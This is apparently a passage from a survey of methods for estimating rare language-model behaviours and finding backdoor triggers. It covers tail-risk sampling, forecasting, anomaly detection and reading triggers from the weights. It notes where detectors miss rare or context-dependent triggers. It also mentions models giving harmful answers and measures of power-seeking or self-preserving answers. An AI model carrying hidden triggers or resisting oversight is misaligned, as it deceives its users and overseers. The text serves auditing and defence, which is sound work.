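For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The best result for the four-layer model, 1.48, equals the loss from underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8 or overestimating every one by a factor of 11. For the constant guess, those factors are 5.3 and 36, so the best method is clearly better than guessing but still imprecise.

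These losses also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which are normally unknown. They did this partly because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that allows estimates of zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no text that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

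Parulekar and Liu add a method based on *multilevel splitting*, which reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with many sets of activations and keeps those with the highest target scores. It then copies these, moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current level, raises the level, and repeats. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the sets, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who is more worried about missing a failure than about a false alarm might therefore still choose QLD.

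Splitting works only if a score rises as the search approaches the rare event. There is no such score outside the pocket in Example B, or for a trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

Wu and Hilton show that QLD, an extrapolation method, needs only about the square root of the usual number of samples if both parts of the activations contribute equally to the target, but gains nothing if one part alone determines it. With more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, because the two parts are not really independent. They still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, since it can work even when no search could find an input that produces the behaviour. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

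All this evidence concerns probabilities of at least 10⁻⁹, but a trigger can be far rarer. If D drew tokens evenly from the vocabulary, a particular two-token phrase would appear in about one in 80 million texts of 30 tokens, which is within the tested range, but a particular three-token phrase would appear in only about one in 4 trillion. If D excludes the trigger, the correct estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every text the model might receive in use.

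### Rare answers to an ordinary prompt

Wu and Hilton always take the highest-scoring token, so the same text always produces the same output. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a model may then misbehave in one answer out of thousands to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this rare misbehaviour in five small open models, using 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took its highest-scoring token, but 74% of them received at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

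To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, they use importance sampling on the answers instead of the prompts. They shift the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, sample from this altered model, and reweight the results to match the original model. Their estimates agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not show how accurate the estimates are when harmful answers are rarest.

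Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For the model Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated chance of about one in a million of getting a harmful answer, but the chance was 19% when a few words were replaced by near-synonyms. This version was the most likely of the 25 to get a harmful answer, and the one-in-a-million estimate is too small to check with 10,000 samples. Even so, such a large change between two ordinary sentences means that a safe result for one wording is weak evidence that another is safe.

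### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries in a small sample

A developer can test perhaps a thousand prompts before release, while users may send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge this gap with the *elicitation probability* p of each prompt, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They convert it to a score,

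ψ = −log(−log p),

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the score of the most dangerous prompt among n rises in a straight line with log n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold. Extending that pattern gives a forecast of 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000, although no prompt in the sample had a probability above 10⁻⁴.

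Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also forecast too low a value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fitted line.

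Another of their experiments comes closer to searching for a context that switches behaviour. They wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, and forecast how strongly the worst of them would push a model towards power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.14 in the cases where a forecast is most useful, which are the questions on which no system prompt in the sample had made such an answer more likely than not.

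The method assumes that the sampled prompts and those the model receives in use come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens if they don't. Even if they do, the method could miss a rare trigger. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a trigger phrase, a sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and so does the line fitted through them. Unless prompts that resemble the trigger also have raised scores, the forecast is the same whether or not the trigger exists.

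### Flat stretches and sharp boundaries between activations

Activations vary continuously, so a researcher can take small steps between them even though the text allows none. Experiments on GPT-2 Large, an older model with 36 layers, do this as follows:

1. Take two texts that differ only in the last token, and record the activations for that token early in the model.
2. Move from the first set of activations to the second in small steps.
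3. Insert each intermediate set into the model, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the outputs of the two original texts.

For some pairs of texts, the output changes steadily along the way. For others, it hardly changes at first, then switches within a few steps from resembling the first text's output to resembling the second's, and hardly changes after that. The flat stretches are called *activation plateaus*, and the switch between them is a sharp boundary. The more layers the activations pass through, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the boundary.

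The effect comes mainly from the model's *MLP blocks*, which process each token separately. Holding the output of these blocks fixed along the path removed the plateaus. Fixing the output of the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, made little difference. The MLP blocks' sensitivity to small changes in their input also peaked at the boundary.

Such a boundary fits the definition of a sharp transition, but it need not correspond to any real input. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so when the text before the last token is fixed, only about 50,000 isolated points in activation space can occur. The path between two of them passes through mixtures that no token produces. A change somewhere along the path is also expected, because the two texts have different outputs.

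A more interesting path would start and end with the same output but cross a different plateau in the middle, as the line through the corner of Example B does. The researcher would still have to find a text whose activations land on that plateau, and there may not be one. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge the same problem with their method, which may find extreme activations that no sequence of tokens produces.

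### Flagging inputs that the model processes unusually

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* monitors a model's activations during use and flags inputs that the model processes unusually. It resembles the out-of-distribution scores from an earlier section, but it can flag ordinary-looking text if the model processes that text differently.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested the idea on versions of the language model Mistral 7B. Each version answers questions accurately when the prompt contains a name from one group and follows an unreliable rule when it contains a name from another. The detector is given only trusted examples, which are easy questions with names from the accurate group. It must then flag the unreliable mode on hard questions with new names.

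The best detector that judged inputs one at a time used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far an input's activations lie from the trusted average, relative to their normal variation in each direction. Its average *AUROC* was 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector also scored about 0.87 on questions where both modes give the same answer, so the output alone could not have revealed the switch. Detectors that could first analyse all the test inputs, without labels, reached 0.94.

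Results varied widely between tasks. EleutherAI used ten sets of questions, after dropping two on which the model had not learned distinct behaviours. The Mahalanobis detector scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten. No method worked consistently on science questions or on judging the sentiment of a text. Detectors that used activations did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while a method that estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer did better. The science questions were probably an unfair test, because "true" was the right answer to more than 95% of the easy ones and "false" to more than 95% of the hard ones.

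Other ideas failed more broadly. Checking whether rewording the question changed the model's answer gave an AUROC of 0.51. In a separate trial on images altered to fool a classifier, the Mahalanobis detector scored about 0.8 for a standard classifier but did no better than chance for one that resists such alterations.

A high AUROC may not be enough if triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that flags 1% of normal inputs raises about 100 false alarms for every input with a trigger.

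### Recovering an unknown trigger

Anomaly detection can't work until someone sends a triggered input. Several recent methods instead try to reconstruct the trigger, mostly for *backdoors*, which are triggers that someone planted deliberately.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Trigger in the Haystack, a Microsoft scanner. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so the scanner extracts memorised text, looks for fragments that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a task where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. It mainly targets fixed phrases and may miss triggers that depend on context.

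*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on such a case, a model whose behaviour switches when a text shows an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. A score based on the model's activations ranked that text second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. The text was a question about a Harry Potter book. It pointed to the right topic but did not reveal the trigger, and would not have set off the switch itself.

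Another approach is to read the weights without running the model, much as one can list a decision tree's split points. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The researchers fixed the ranking rule before building the test triggers, so they could not have tuned it to them. With only 14 cases, the true success rate could still be as low as 81%, at 95% confidence.

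The method did less well on eight models made to resist it. In each, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but not overall. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not know which part to trust. Even a correct result gives only one token, so the auditor still has to query the model to find the rest of the phrase and its effect.

### What the tester must know in advance

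Some of these methods need examples of the switched behaviour, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger may not have. *LLM Forensics* (2026), the clearest example, studies harmless triggers that make a model continue an English text in French or German. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but finding them required prompts already known to contain the trigger. The features that detected a trigger did not always control the model's response to it.

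| Method | Needs an example of the switched behaviour? | What else the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the probability of a rare output | No, but the tester must name the output | A distribution of texts |
| Sampling answers from an altered model | Yes, harmful examples to compare with harmless ones | Prompts and a way to judge answers |
| Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts | No, but the tester must define the behaviour | Prompts like those in actual use |
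| Moving between activations | No | Two texts |
| Anomaly detection | No | Trusted examples of normal behaviour |
| Trigger in the Haystack | No | Access to the model's internals |
| Ranking tokens from the weights | No | The weights |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Yes, prompts that contain the trigger | Similar prompts without it |

Having to name the behaviour is a serious restriction, even when no example of it is needed. A tester who estimates how often a model gives dangerous chemical advice learns nothing about a trigger that makes it write insecure code.
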